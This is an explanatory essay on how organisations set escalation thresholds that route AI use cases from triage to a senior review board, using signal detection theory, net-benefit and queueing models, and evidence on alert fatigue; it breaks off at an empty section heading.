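# Setting escalation thresholds for AI deployment review without overwhelming reviewers

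## How an AI use case reaches a senior review board

In an AI deployment review, an organisation decides whether a proposed use of AI may go ahead, and on what conditions. The proposed use, called a use case, can be a product, feature, model release or application that a team wants to launch. Hospitals, public agencies and technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, run such reviews, and some laws now classify AI uses by risk.

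Few organisations have enough experts to examine every use case closely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in the playbook to its AI risk framework that resources for managing risk are finite, so they should go to the most material issues. Review therefore tends to run in stages. The first is triage, in which a form, a rule, a piece of software or a junior reviewer sorts the use cases to determine who will look at each one. Only some go on to the senior review board, the small group with authority to approve, change or stop them. The escalation threshold is the rule or score above which a use case goes to that board. If it is too low, the board spends its time on harmless proposals, but if it is too high, a dangerous one can launch without the board seeing it.

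Even a few submissions a month can create a backlog at a single organisation. Elion's *New Report Finds Health Systems Overwhelmed by AI Demand*, a November 2025 press release, draws on a survey and on interviews with leaders from more than 20 US health systems. Most systems receive four to six AI submissions a month, and half finalise fewer than three decisions. Over three-quarters run the programme with two or fewer dedicated staff. Elion sells help with vetting health technology, so it has a reason to emphasise the strain, but a system that receives five submissions and makes three decisions a month would still add 24 submissions to its backlog each year.

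### From intake form to committee

A hypothetical outpatient department wants a chatbot that asks patients about their symptoms and ranks them for appointments, sickest first. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes the review pathway at Advocate Health, a large US health system, in enough detail to follow the chatbot through it.

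The process starts with the "business owner", the leader responsible for deploying the tool, who must be a clinical leader if the tool is clinical. The owner fills in an intake form covering the problem, the intended use, the expected benefits, the evidence on performance, any approval from the US Food and Drug Administration, and the risks, including the worst case. For the chatbot, the worst case is that a patient describes a heart attack in vague words and is placed at the bottom of the list.

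A member of the data science team then works through ten screening questions, and a tool counts as low-risk only if it passes all ten. The chatbot fails the question of whether the tool could lead to decisions that differ between social groups, because the reviewer must answer yes wherever disparities already exist, and access to healthcare resources is a listed example. About half of the tools reviewed at Advocate Health have come out as low-risk. This figure helps estimate reviewers' workload but doesn't show that the screening is accurate, since a careless screen could also pass half of the tools.

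The chatbot moves on to an in-depth review by the data scientist and the business owner, who call in other specialists when needed. This review requires stronger evidence of safety, since "uncertain" counts as high risk on several questions, just as a bad answer does. Another question is whether the tool automates an action, without human review, in a way that may harm patients' health. If the chatbot books the slots itself, the answer is yes, which alone makes the whole tool high risk. If a nurse checks every ranking first, this question no longer makes the tool high risk, though others still might.

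Every tool labeled high-risk goes to the AI Governance committee, the senior review board in this system. The committee can approve the tool under high-risk conditions, send it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it.

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) describes a different arrangement at Bryan Health, where a workgroup of leaders decides which proposals need full review. Five specialist groups (clinical, IT and security, legal and compliance, quality, and data analytics) carry out that review, each with its own 12-question assessment. A full review therefore involves 60 questions, so the workgroup's decision has a large effect on how much work a proposal creates.

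### Three ways to escalate

A mandatory trigger is a feature of a use case that sends it to the board whatever its score. The automation question at Advocate Health is one example. Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*, a template for public agencies, similarly lists systems that always need a full AI review, first by the agency's chief AI officer and then by higher authorities if needed. The list includes facial recognition that searches for one face among many, and any system that automates a decision that traditionally requires human review. The chatbot is therefore on the list if nurses rank the patients today. Triggers are easy to apply and hard to dispute, but they catch harmless use cases along with dangerous ones and miss dangers that nobody thought to list.

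The second method is a score with a cut-off. The UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) has teams rate each risk from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, multiply the two ratings, and compare the result with a risk appetite, ideally one that the department's board has signed off. Suppose the chatbot's team rates a dangerous delay as "unlikely" (a 5% to 20% chance), which scores 2, and its impact as major, which scores 4. The product is 8. If a colleague puts the chance just under 5%, the likelihood score drops to 1 and the product to 4. For a new kind of tool, teams have little past data to show which estimate is right, a difficulty noted in the toolkit.

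Multiplying impact by likelihood can also give very different risks the same score. A catastrophic risk with a likelihood under 5% scores 5 × 1 = 5, and a negligible nuisance that is almost certain to happen scores 1 × 5 = 5, so any cut-off based on the product alone treats them alike. The impact scale needs local adjustment too. It rates a delay of more than 24 hours in access to a service as catastrophic, which would include the normal wait at a clinic with a six-week waiting list.

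Wells and colleagues rejected composite scores because, they argue, the data to calculate them reliably rarely exist and a weighted total can dilute one important risk among several reassuring answers. *ONRAMP-AI-VRAR*, a protocol for AI-supported immersive psychotherapy, limits this dilution by having practitioners escalate to a committee when the total crosses 8 or when any single factor rises by a point or more. Srivastava (2026), in *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, goes further and never multiplies ratings. Severity, spread and difficulty of recovery each get a level, the worst of them sets the level for business consequences, and a veto overrides every other rule. Srivastava demonstrates the scheme only on synthetic cases, so its performance on real proposals is an open question.

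Finally, a reviewer can escalate a use case on their own judgement. At Advocate Health, the last screening question is whether the reviewer has any other significant concern, and a yes is enough to send the tool to the committee. The Digital Government Hub template's rule of thumb for doubtful cases is to choose the higher risk category and do the full review. A reviewer can notice something new that no list covers, but the decision then depends on who is reviewing that week and how busy they are.

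In practice, the methods overlap. A trigger such as "Is there reasonable potential for adverse effects that are more than minor?" still requires someone to judge what counts as reasonable and what counts as minor, and two careful people could answer it differently for the same chatbot.

### The team that wants to launch supplies the facts

At Advocate Health, the business owner writes the intake form and finds the supporting documents. Under the Digital Government Hub template, the department that wants the system completes the impact assessment and the vendor completes a fact sheet. Joyce and colleagues have the deployment team document the risks and submit the evidence. It makes sense for these people to supply the information because they know the tool and the workflow best, but they also want the system approved.

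The main worry is that an enthusiastic team will tend to choose a truthful description that makes its system sound less risky. The chatbot's team could truthfully write that the chatbot "matches patients to appointment slots", and the Digital Government Hub template gives matching users to appointment time slots as an example of a low-risk system. The team could also truthfully write that the chatbot "decides how soon a sick person sees a doctor", which is much closer to the healthcare decisions that the template treats as high-risk.

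Srivastava proposes reviewing a use case only at a stated scope: how much authority the system has, who checks it, how many cases it handles and for whom. Srivastava's example is a refund tool that could recommend refunds to a human, pay each one after approval, or pay them by itself up to a cap. These versions share the same business idea but carry very different risks. For the chatbot, the form would have to state whether a nurse sees every ranking, some of them or none.

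As a second safeguard, Joyce and colleagues recommend that a separate governance team review the submission, if possible with no members from the deployment team. Independence matters because, as Wells and colleagues note, a conversation between data scientist and business owner can change the screening answers and return a tool to the low-risk category. The change may reflect a corrected misunderstanding or mere persuasion, and the revised form would look the same either way. Wells and colleagues also want reviewers to have the power to reject a request that lacks adequate documentation. Changing the escalation threshold does little to catch a dangerous use case if the submission omits the danger.

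### Four outcomes and how to count them

A high-risk case is a use case that a full and competent review would change or stop because of the harm it could do. Advocate Health's "high risk" label, by contrast, is a forecast that reviewers make before the committee meets. Reviewers can correctly label a case as high risk or not, miss a high-risk case, or flag a case that isn't high-risk, which gives four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented and cover 200 use cases, or forty months of submissions at five a month.

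| | High-risk case | Not a high-risk case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Triage escalates it** | 8 caught | 32 needless escalations | 40 |
| **Triage does not escalate it** | 2 missed cases | 158 rightly kept from the board | 160 |
| **Total** | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The base rate is the share of all submissions that are high-risk, here 10 of 200, or 5%. Sensitivity is the share of high-risk cases that triage escalates, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Positive predictive value is the share of escalated cases that are high-risk, here 8 of 40, or 20%. This triage catches most high-risk cases, but four out of five cases it sends to the board did not need to go there. This is normal when the base rate is low, because even a modest error rate among the 190 harmless cases produces more false alarms than there are high-risk cases.

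An organisation knows the outcomes in the top row of the table because the board has reviewed those cases. It cannot easily find the two missed cases among the 160 that nobody senior examined. Positive predictive value is therefore fairly easy to measure, while sensitivity is hard to measure. A manager who relies on positive predictive value will be tempted to raise the threshold.

### The comparison with clinical alerts

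Hospitals have faced a similar problem for years. Their software warns clinicians about drug interactions, abnormal readings and overdue checks. Expert attention is scarce there too, serious cases are rare, and most warnings are false or unimportant. But unlike AI review boards, hospitals have logs of how experts responded to tens of thousands of individual warnings.

The terms "override" and "alert fatigue" come from that field. An override is a recipient's decision to dismiss an alert and go ahead. If a doctor sees 100 warnings and dismisses 90, the override rate is 90%. If 87 of those 90 were irrelevant, the doctor was wrong to dismiss only three. Alert fatigue is a decline in how often people respond to warnings after receiving many, especially unhelpful ones. The same doctor would show alert fatigue if they heeded nine out of ten serious warnings in weeks with 20 alerts, but six out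 of ten once the weekly number had climbed to 200. The 90% override rate alone would not establish alert fatigue, since most of the dismissed warnings were irrelevant.

*Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, explains that most alerts are clinically inconsequential and that clinicians come to ignore the critical ones along with the rest. People who complain about a flooded review board fear that its reviewers will do the same with the cases they receive.

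The two settings differ most in speed. Wang, Goh and colleagues (2022), in *Habit and Automaticity in Medical Alert Override*, studied 66,049 appearances of one alert about urinary catheters at a hospital campus in Singapore. The 1,152 physicians dismissed 91.2% of them, and dismissed 72.5% in under three seconds. Average handling time fell from 5.90 seconds at a physician's first exposure to 2.43 seconds at the sixtieth. The alert reappeared each time a physician opened the record until somebody dealt with it, which inflates the dismissal rate, but responses this fast still leave little time for thought.

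A senior review board can't be expected to decide within seconds. Its nearest long-standing equivalent is the ethics committee that reviews research on human subjects. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* describes one such committee that took a median of 53 days to review and approve large commercial drug trials. That committee was unusually slow, partly because it repeated scientific review already done elsewhere.

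The volume differs just as much. AHRQ cites a study in which primary care clinicians at the US Department of Veterans Affairs received more than 100 alerts a day. The board in the invented table receives one case a month, so it would need five years to reach its sixtieth, and no two cases would be the same. The reflex that Wang and colleagues measured could hardly form under those conditions, although it might in the junior reviewers who do the triage, or at a large company with thousands of submissions.

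A needless escalation, however, takes far more time than a needless alert. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites a health system whose software interrupted clinicians 53,106 times a month, taking about 71 hours in total, or just under five seconds per alert. A board of ten people that gives a case two hours spends twenty hours on it, as much time as roughly 15,000 of those alerts. Too many escalations will therefore probably leave serious cases waiting behind trivial ones, or lead members to skim the papers because the last dozen proposals were fine. Skimming at least resembles alert fatigue, but waiting is a separate problem that extra staff or a faster procedure can ease without any change to the threshold.

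Choosing a threshold requires evidence of how many more high-risk cases a lower one would bring to the board, and how many needless escalations the board can receive before it becomes slower or worse at judging the cases that matter.

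## What theory says about where to set the threshold

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of yes-or-no decisions on ambiguous evidence. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then applied it to perception, most influentially in David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook *Signal Detection Theory and Psychophysics*. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) extends it to diagnosis generally, from reading mammograms to inspecting aircraft wings for cracks. Triage of AI use cases has the same structure, since someone with incomplete evidence about a proposal must either escalate it or let it pass.

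The theory separates the accuracy of triage from the strictness of its threshold. An organisation can change its threshold in an afternoon, but accuracy improves only when the people or software doing the triage get better evidence or combine it better, which usually takes longer.

### Scores that overlap

Swets and colleagues illustrate the idea with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye. In their simplified example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A reading of 5 must come from a healthy eye and a reading of 45 from a diseased one, but a reading of 25 could come from either. A doctor who has only the reading must pick a cut-off, say 30, and classify everyone at or above it as likely to have glaucoma. Any cut-off between 10 and 40 will misclassify some people.

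The results below follow from an invented example, a large company that receives 2,000 use cases a year, of which 40 (2%) are high-risk. Triage gives each use case a risk score. The scores of the 1,960 harmless cases form a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the scores of the high-risk cases form a curve of the same shape centred on 2. The theory's measure of discriminability, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two centres in standard deviations, which here is 2. If d′ were 0, the curves would coincide and the score would be useless.

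| Cut-off | Cases escalated | High-risk cases among them | Missed cases | Needless escalations | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 642 | 37 | 3 | 605 | 6% |
| 1.0 | 345 | 34 | 6 | 311 | 10% |
| 1.5 | 159 | 28 | 12 | 131 | 17% |

Each time the cut-off is lowered, a smaller share of the added cases is high-risk. Lowering it from 1.5 to 1.0 sends the board 186 more cases, six of them high-risk, or one in 31. Lowering it again to 0.5 adds 297 cases, of which fewer than four are high-risk, or one in 81. The positive predictive value at that cut-off is higher, about one in 17, because it averages the new cases with the more suspicious ones that the board was already receiving, so it doesn't show how few of the new cases are high-risk.

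The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless cases that triage escalates. Each point on the curve is one cut-off, and the whole curve shows every trade-off available at a given level of accuracy. In the example, a cut-off of 1.0 gives a sensitivity of 84% and a false-positive rate of 16%. Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises them to 93% and 31%.

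Organisations often end up at a point on the curve that nobody chose. Swets and colleagues compare two equally accurate HIV blood tests whose manufacturers had set different cut-offs. One test detected 95% of infected samples and wrongly flagged 17% of uninfected ones, while the other detected 92% and wrongly flagged 5%. Individual inspectors can differ even more. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases and had technicians look for cracks, 121 using ultrasound and 133 using eddy currents. Some technicians wrongly flagged almost none of the sound specimens, while others flagged nearly all of them. If a company's junior reviewers escalate on their own judgement, their thresholds could vary just as widely without the company knowing it.

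### Better information reduces both errors

Moving the cut-off trades missed cases for needless escalations, but a more accurate score can reduce both. Suppose better evidence raised d′ from 2 to 3. A cut-off of 2.0 would then miss six high-risk cases, the same number that a cut-off of 1.0 missed before, but needless escalations would fall from 311 to 45. If the company instead kept the cut-off at 1.5, needless escalations would stay at 131 and missed cases would fall from 12 to three.

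Radiologists made gains of this kind in an experiment that Swets and colleagues describe. General radiologists judged whether abnormalities on mammograms were malignant, and at a false-positive rate of 20% they detected 67% of the cancers. When they rated each image against a checklist of visual features and received a statistical estimate based on those ratings, they could detect 80% at the same false-positive rate, or keep detecting 67% and cut the false-positive rate to 8%. The checklist came from specialists, and the generalists matched the specialists' accuracy when they used it. An AI review programme could try something similar by working out which intake questions its most experienced reviewers rely on. But it would need enough past cases with known outcomes to weight the answers, and few programmes have many.

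The invented d′ of 2 is generous. It corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 0.92, which means that a randomly chosen high-risk case would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 92% of the time. A statistical tool for predicting violence by discharged psychiatric patients reached 0.82, which Swets and colleagues call relatively high for predicting behaviour. At that accuracy, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.3, a triage that escalated 345 cases would miss about 15 high-risk ones instead of six. An intake form filled in by an optimistic product team may well be less accurate still.

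### Putting a price on each error

Choosing among the points on the curve requires a view of how bad each error is. Let M be the cost of a missed case and N the cost of a needless escalation, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Let p be the base rate. If triage lets a case with score x pass, the expected cost is M times the probability that the case is high-risk. If triage escalates it, the expected cost is N times the probability that it is harmless. Escalation is therefore the cheaper choice when

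P(high-risk given x) × M > P(harmless given x) × N.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that this case is high-risk are the base-rate odds, p/(1−p), multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the height of the high-risk curve at x divided by the height of the harmless curve. Rearranging gives the rule: escalate when

likelihood ratio > ((1−p)/p) × (N/M).

Swets and colleagues credit the formula to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox, who derived it in 1954. The full formula also includes the benefits of the two kinds of correct decision.

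In the example, (1−p)/p is 0.98/0.02, or 49. The two curves cross at a score of 1.0, where the likelihood ratio is 1, so a cut-off of 1.0 is optimal if a missed case is 49 times as bad as a needless escalation. For these curves the likelihood ratio at score x is e^(2x−2), and dividing 49 by it gives how many times as bad a missed case must be for a cut-off of x to be optimal. A company that uses 1.5 is acting as if a missed case were 18 times as bad as a needless escalation, and one that uses 0.5 is acting as if it were 133 times as bad.

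The base rate matters as much as the costs. Manufacturers chose the cut-offs for those HIV tests for screening donated blood, and nobody changed them when clinics began testing people. Infection rates ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. With costs held constant, the optimal likelihood ratio would fall from about 3,000 for the donors to near 1 for the clinic visitors. By the same reasoning, a company should copy another company's escalation threshold, or use one threshold for both its internal office tools and its medical products, only if the share of dangerous proposals is similar.

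### Asking how many cases the board would read

Few review boards could put a number on the harm from a missed case, but they might be able to say how many similar cases they would read to find one they would stop. Medical researchers use a question of this kind to calculate net benefit. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) start from the probability of disease at which a patient would opt for treatment, and infer from it how the patient weighs needless treatment against untreated disease. *Decision curve analysis revisited* gives the relationship as a formula: the threshold probability equals the loss from a needless treatment divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from a needed one. A board willing to read 50 cases to find one it would stop has a threshold probability of 1/50, or 2%. The other 49 cases were harmless, so the board treats finding that one as worth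 49 needless escalations.

Net benefit is the number of cases caught minus the number of needless escalations, converted at this exchange rate. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) gives an invented example of 100 men who might need a prostate biopsy, 25 of whom have aggressive cancer. Biopsying every man finds all 25 cancers, with 75 unnecessary biopsies. Using a new marker to choose whom to biopsy finds 22, with 50 unnecessary biopsies. For a urologist who would do ten biopsies to find one cancer, each unnecessary biopsy counts as a ninth of a cancer found. The net benefit is then 25 − 75/9 = 16.7 for biopsying everyone and 22 − 50/9 = 16.4 for the marker, so using the marker is slightly worse. If the urologist would do only five biopsies per cancer, the marker is better, with a net benefit of 9.5 compared with 6.25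 for biopsying everyone.

Applied to the 2,000 use cases, the same sum gives the following net benefits, in high-risk cases per year.

| Cost of a missed case, in needless escalations | Cut-off 0.5 | Cut-off 1.0 | Cut-off 1.5 | Escalate everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 18 | 21 | −58 |
| 49 | 25 | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| 150 | 33 | 32 | 27 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 33 | 28 | 38 |

Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing strategies across the range of exchange rates that reasonable people might hold. Of the three cut-offs, 1.0 has the highest net benefit at every exchange rate between about 30 and 80. If one board member puts the rate at 35 and another at 75, they can therefore both adopt 1.0 without settling their disagreement.

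### A board with room for eight cases a week

The calculation so far puts no limit on how many cases from triage the board can decide. Suppose the limit is eight a week for 50 weeks, or 400 a year. In the simplest queueing model, M/M/1, cases arrive at random, the board takes them one at a time, and review times vary randomly around an average. The average time from arrival to decision is then 1/(capacity − arrivals), with both in cases per week.

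At a cut-off of 1.5, about 3.2 cases arrive each week and a decision takes 0.2 weeks on average. At 1.0, 6.9 cases arrive each week and a decision takes 0.9 weeks. At 0.5, 12.8 cases arrive each week, nearly five more than the board can decide, so the backlog grows indefinitely. After one year it would contain about 242 cases, or 30 weeks of work.

The middle cut-off leaves little slack. If submissions grew by 10%, it would escalate 379 cases a year and the average time to a decision would rise from 0.9 to 2.4 weeks. If they grew by 20%, the escalated cases would exceed the board's capacity. A company that sets its threshold by this year's workload could therefore have a backlog that keeps growing next year, even if it changes none of its rules.

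Uneven review times make the wait longer. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses a more general formula, in which the average wait before a review starts is the product of a congestion factor, a variability factor and the average review time. The variability factor is (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. M/M/1 corresponds to c² = 1. If most proposals took an hour but a few took several days, c² might be 3, and the average wait at the middle cut-off would double from about 0.8 to 1.6 weeks. These figures are rough because a real board meets on fixed days and can hold extra sessions or take urgent cases first, but waits would still rise sharply near full capacity.

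### When a crowded board misses more

Waiting for review inconveniences the team that wants to launch, but it does not expose the public to the system as long as the launch is held until the review is done. A greater danger is that the board keeps up by reading each case less thoroughly. It could get through 642 cases in a year by giving each one about 60% of the usual time.

Bartolucci and Vivo argue that such a response can be rational. They model people who check AI-written drafts and can choose which ones to examine. In their model, a reviewer examines a draft only if the probability of an error exceeds θ/(κK), where θ is the loss from delaying everything else in the queue, κ is how quickly review reduces the risk, and K is the loss if an error escapes. A longer queue raises θ, so reviewers examine fewer drafts, and examine those less thoroughly. In one illustration, they made risky drafts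 more common and changed nothing else. The extra checking lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from 11% to 33%, so reviewers became less thorough even though more drafts deserved attention. The result is theoretical, and a board has more discretion over its time than the model allows, but it would face a similar incentive.

Suppose, for illustration, that the board recognises 65% of the high-risk cases it receives when it reviews 642 cases a year, 85% when it reviews 345 and 95% when it reviews 159. Recognition could fall at higher loads partly because reviewers rush and partly because high-risk cases are rarer among those they see, and people tend to miss more targets when targets are rare. The board would then stop about 29 high-risk cases a year at the middle cut-off, 26 at the highest and 24 at the lowest, even though it receives the most high-risk cases at the lowest.

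The ranking depends on the assumed percentages. The lowest cut-off would catch the most high-risk cases if the board could still recognise more than about 77% of them at the full load of 642. The highest cut-off would catch the most if the board recognised less than 78% at a load of 345. A company choosing among these cut-offs would need to measure how its own board performs under different loads.

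Crowding also raises the price of the middle cut-off. Compared with 1.5, it adds 180 needless escalations a year. When the board recognised everything, this bought six more high-risk cases, at 30 needless escalations each. With the assumed recognition rates it buys only 2.3, at about 77 each. At a cost ratio of 49, the stricter cut-off is therefore cheaper overall, even though the middle one catches more. (The cost of a needless escalation should then include staff time and delayed launches but not the board's lost attention, which the recognition rates already cover.)

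Sorkin and Woods (1985) studied this interaction in *Systems with Human Monitors*. They modelled an automated monitor that alerts a human operator, as in a cockpit or a power plant control room, and treated the pair as one detection system. Designers usually choose the alarm threshold that gives the best balance of detections and false alarms for the monitor alone. Sorkin and Woods found that this threshold does not give the best performance for the monitor and operator together, and that adjusting the monitor to the operator's workload can bring large gains. A company reviewing AI deployments should therefore judge its triage by how many high-risk cases the board stops. If the triage team reports only its own sensitivity, its results will look best at the 0.5 cut-off, even though the board performs worst there.

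### Two cut-offs with specialists between them

With a single cut-off, triage has to treat a doubtful case as either dangerous or harmless. US law schools use two cut-offs instead. Swets and colleagues describe how a school calculates an index from each applicant's undergraduate grades and admission test score. It normally admits applicants above the upper cut-off and rejects those below the lower one, unless something unusual turns up elsewhere in the application. The admissions committee spends most of its effort on the people in between.

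The clearest high-risk cases need the board's authority, while doubtful ones mainly need further investigation. The company could therefore send cases that score above 2.0 straight to the board, send those between 0.5 and 2.0 to specialists in privacy, security or the relevant field, and let the rest proceed. The board would receive 65 cases directly, 20 of them high-risk. The specialists would receive 577, of which about 17 are high-risk. If they forwarded 85% of those 17 and 10% of the harmless ones, the board would see about 135 cases a year in total, including 35 high-risk ones. If it recognised 95% of the high-risk cases, as it does when it receives 159 cases, it would stop 33. The best single cut-off stopped 29 and gave the board more than twice as many cases.

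The design requires a specialist team that reviews between 11 and 12 cases a week. Its reviews can be narrower than the board's, and the company can hire more specialists more easily than it can find more senior executives with time to spare. The design does better than the single cut-off only if the specialists recognise at least about 58% of the high-risk cases they receive.

Specialists also need evidence of their own. Sorkin and Woods treat the machine and the human as observing noisy channels that are partly correlated, so the same disturbance may mislead both. A specialist who reads only the intake form that produced the score will probably repeat triage's mistakes, because neither review includes a danger that the form omits. Half an hour with the working system might be more useful than a second careful reading of the form.

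Content moderators on social platforms use a version of the two-cut-off design, in which software removes posts above the upper cut-off, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) criticises the usual practice of fixing both cut-offs in advance, because the numbers of posts and available reviewers vary from hour to hour, so fixed cut-offs overload reviewers at some times and leave them idle at others. The paper proposes sending a post to a person only when the expected loss from relying on the software exceeds the estimated loss from delay, which is judged by how many similar posts are already waiting. In simulations, this rule did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue. The paper also argues against choosing posts only by how close their average score is to the borderline, because a type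 of post that is usually harmless but occasionally terrible can deserve review more than one that is consistently borderline.

Several papers from 2026 let the threshold move with the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* makes the cost of consulting an expert depend on how busy the experts are. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* raises the permitted error rate when reviewers are short of time, so that fewer cases reach them. *Flow-by-Flow* treats reviewers' capacity as an explicit cap. The cap protects their time, but the backlog stays bounded only if the institution also controls how much enters the queue, for example by raising the entry threshold like a congestion charge.

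A moving threshold suits AI deployment review less well than content moderation, because a use case that has not launched can't do harm while it waits for review, as a post can. If the threshold rose with the queue, the symptom-ranking chatbot might go to the board in a quiet month but not in a busy one, and a team that knew this could time its submission to avoid the board. It would be safer to keep the lower cut-off fixed and move only the upper one. In a busy month, more cases would then go to specialists before the board, but no case would go unreviewed because of the queue.

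### Costs that nobody agrees on

The formula needs a cost ratio, and professionals who face the same decision can disagree widely about it. Swets and colleagues cite a survey of medical directors at AIDS counselling and testing centres. A quarter would discuss reduced life expectancy with a patient once the probability of infection passed 15%, but half would wait until it reached 95%. Swets and colleagues also say that no court has ever specified how many safe people a hospital should detain to prevent the release of one who turns out to be violent.

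They answer that any consistent threshold implies some ratio, so refusing to name one only hides it from criticism. This is right, and a board could benefit from learning that its current cut-off treats a missed case as equivalent to 18 needless escalations. But an explicit ratio can still be badly wrong. In the 2,000-case example, reducing the ratio from 49 to 4.9 lowers the optimal number of escalations from 345 to about 48, and raising it to 490 increases the number to about 1,140. Comparing a range of ratios, as Vickers and colleagues suggest, settles moderate disagreements but not one that spans a factor of a hundred.

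### Rare catastrophes

Using a single figure for the harm of a missed case also assumes that the average is meaningful. Suppose that 39 of the 40 high-risk cases would each do as much harm as 20 needless escalations, and that one would do as much as 5,000. The average is about 145, which puts the cut-off near 0.46 and leads to about 670 escalations a year. The company would be sending its board many ordinary cases because of one extreme case, and the overloaded board might then fail to recognise that case.

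If reviewers can name a feature that marks the extraordinary cases, a mandatory trigger solves the problem with fewer escalations. The remaining cases, with a loss of 20 for each one missed, then need only about 170 escalations. Even if the trigger also caught 100 harmless cases, the board would receive about 270 in total. In theoretical terms, a trigger is a very low threshold for one class of cases, justified by the very high loss from missing one.

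A trigger has to be narrow to work. Swets and colleagues point out that cracks in aircraft wings are so rare that even moderate or strict thresholds tend to produce an unworkable number of false positives. Grounding a plane on the slightest suspicion is therefore impractical, even though a missed crack could kill everyone on board. They also cite a detector of plastic explosives that the US Federal Aviation Administration considered for luggage. It would have detected 95% of explosives and wrongly flagged 5% of other bags. By one estimate, it would have raised five million false alarms for every real detection. A trigger such as "the system uses personal data" could similarly overwhelm a review board with false alarms.

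### Unknown base rates and uneven scores

The company in the example knows that 2% of its use cases are high-risk. A real company has to estimate this base rate because it cannot easily count the cases it missed. With the cost ratio fixed at 49, the optimal number of escalations rises from about 190 a year if the true base rate is 1% to about 570 if it is 4%. The board could easily handle 190 escalations a year but could not handle 570.

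The two bell curves are another convenient assumption, and a single d′ describes accuracy fully only if they have the same spread. The ROC curve is then a straight line with a slope of 1 when plotted on suitably scaled axes. Swets (1986), in *Form of Empirical ROCs in Discrimination and Diagnostic Tasks*, collected real curves from laboratory tasks and practical diagnosis and found that straight lines fitted them well, but with varying slopes. High-risk AI use cases could easily be more varied than harmless ones, since a system can be dangerous in many unrelated ways. If the high-risk scores were one and a half times as spread out, a cut-off of 1.0 would miss ten high-risk cases instead of six. To miss only six, the company would have to lower the cut-off to 0.5 and accept 605 needless escalations.

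### Dangers that the score does not measure

Suppose five of the 40 high-risk cases involve a new kind of harm that no intake question covers, so they score like harmless ones. A cut-off of 1.0 would escalate 16% of them by chance, or fewer than one on average. Lowering it to 0.5 would nearly double the board's workload and still escalate only one or two of the five.

Psychologists call a milder form of the problem the "broken leg" case. A statistical rule predicts with 84% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tomorrow, but an observer knows that the professor has just broken a leg, so the observer should overrule the prediction. How often people should have that power is disputed, and Swets and colleagues report mixed evidence. Weather forecasters consistently improve computer predictions of temperature and rain by adjusting them. Some researchers who predict violence think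 that clinicians' adjustments help, but the developers of one leading tool came to believe that such adjustments do harm.

In AI triage, a reviewer who overrides a high score risks missing a case that needed escalation. By the reckoning above, that might be 49 times as bad as a needless escalation, which is the risk of overriding a low score. Reviewers should therefore be free to escalate any case on their own judgement, as Advocate Health's last screening question allows, but should need a second opinion before deciding not to send a high-scoring case to the board.

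Reviewers' reasons for escalating can also help repair the score. Swets and colleagues note that a change in scanning technique can make a statistical rule for reading medical images out of date within months, and that people must then work out which new features matter before anyone can recalculate the weights. AI products change at least as quickly. If reviewers keep escalating low-scoring cases for the same unlisted reason, the intake form probably needs a new question.

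## Laboratory experiments on false alarms and rare targets

The comparison of cut-offs used invented figures for how often a busy board recognises a high-risk case. Psychologists have found that people respond less to warnings that are often false and miss more targets when targets are rare, and both effects are relevant to the real figures. Most of the participants were students who made hundreds of quick decisions with little at stake, so some of the results apply better to junior reviewers than to a board.

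### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond less to a warning after earlier warnings have proved false. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied it in the laboratory and published the results in the 1984 book *Cry Wolf*. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, cancelled it, and then threatened them again. They showed weaker bodily signs of fear the second time.

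Later researchers measured behaviour as well as feelings. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, varied the proportion of warnings that were genuine (the positive predictive value) and found that people reacted more slowly when it was low. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye task and interrupted it with cockpit-style alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, a pattern called probability matching, so they answered roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The other 10% took an all-or-none approach.

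Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is usually a poor strategy. Suppose 100 alarms sound, 25 are true, and the operator can't tell which. Answering 25 at random catches about six true alarms and misses 19. The operator should answer all 100 if a missed alarm is more than three times as bad as a needless response, and none if it is less than three times as bad. Similarly, a board that received 345 cases, 34 of them high-risk, and properly read a random tenth would find only three or four of the high-risk cases.

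A board has a better chance than the students of avoiding this mistake. *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* found that people matched even when money was at stake and there was no pattern to exploit, but many of them rated the better strategy as superior once the researchers described it. Those who matched also scored lower on a test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers. Matching therefore seems to be an intuitive habit that deliberation can overcome, and a board could overcome it in advance by setting a minimum amount of reading for every escalated case.

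### Compliance and reliance

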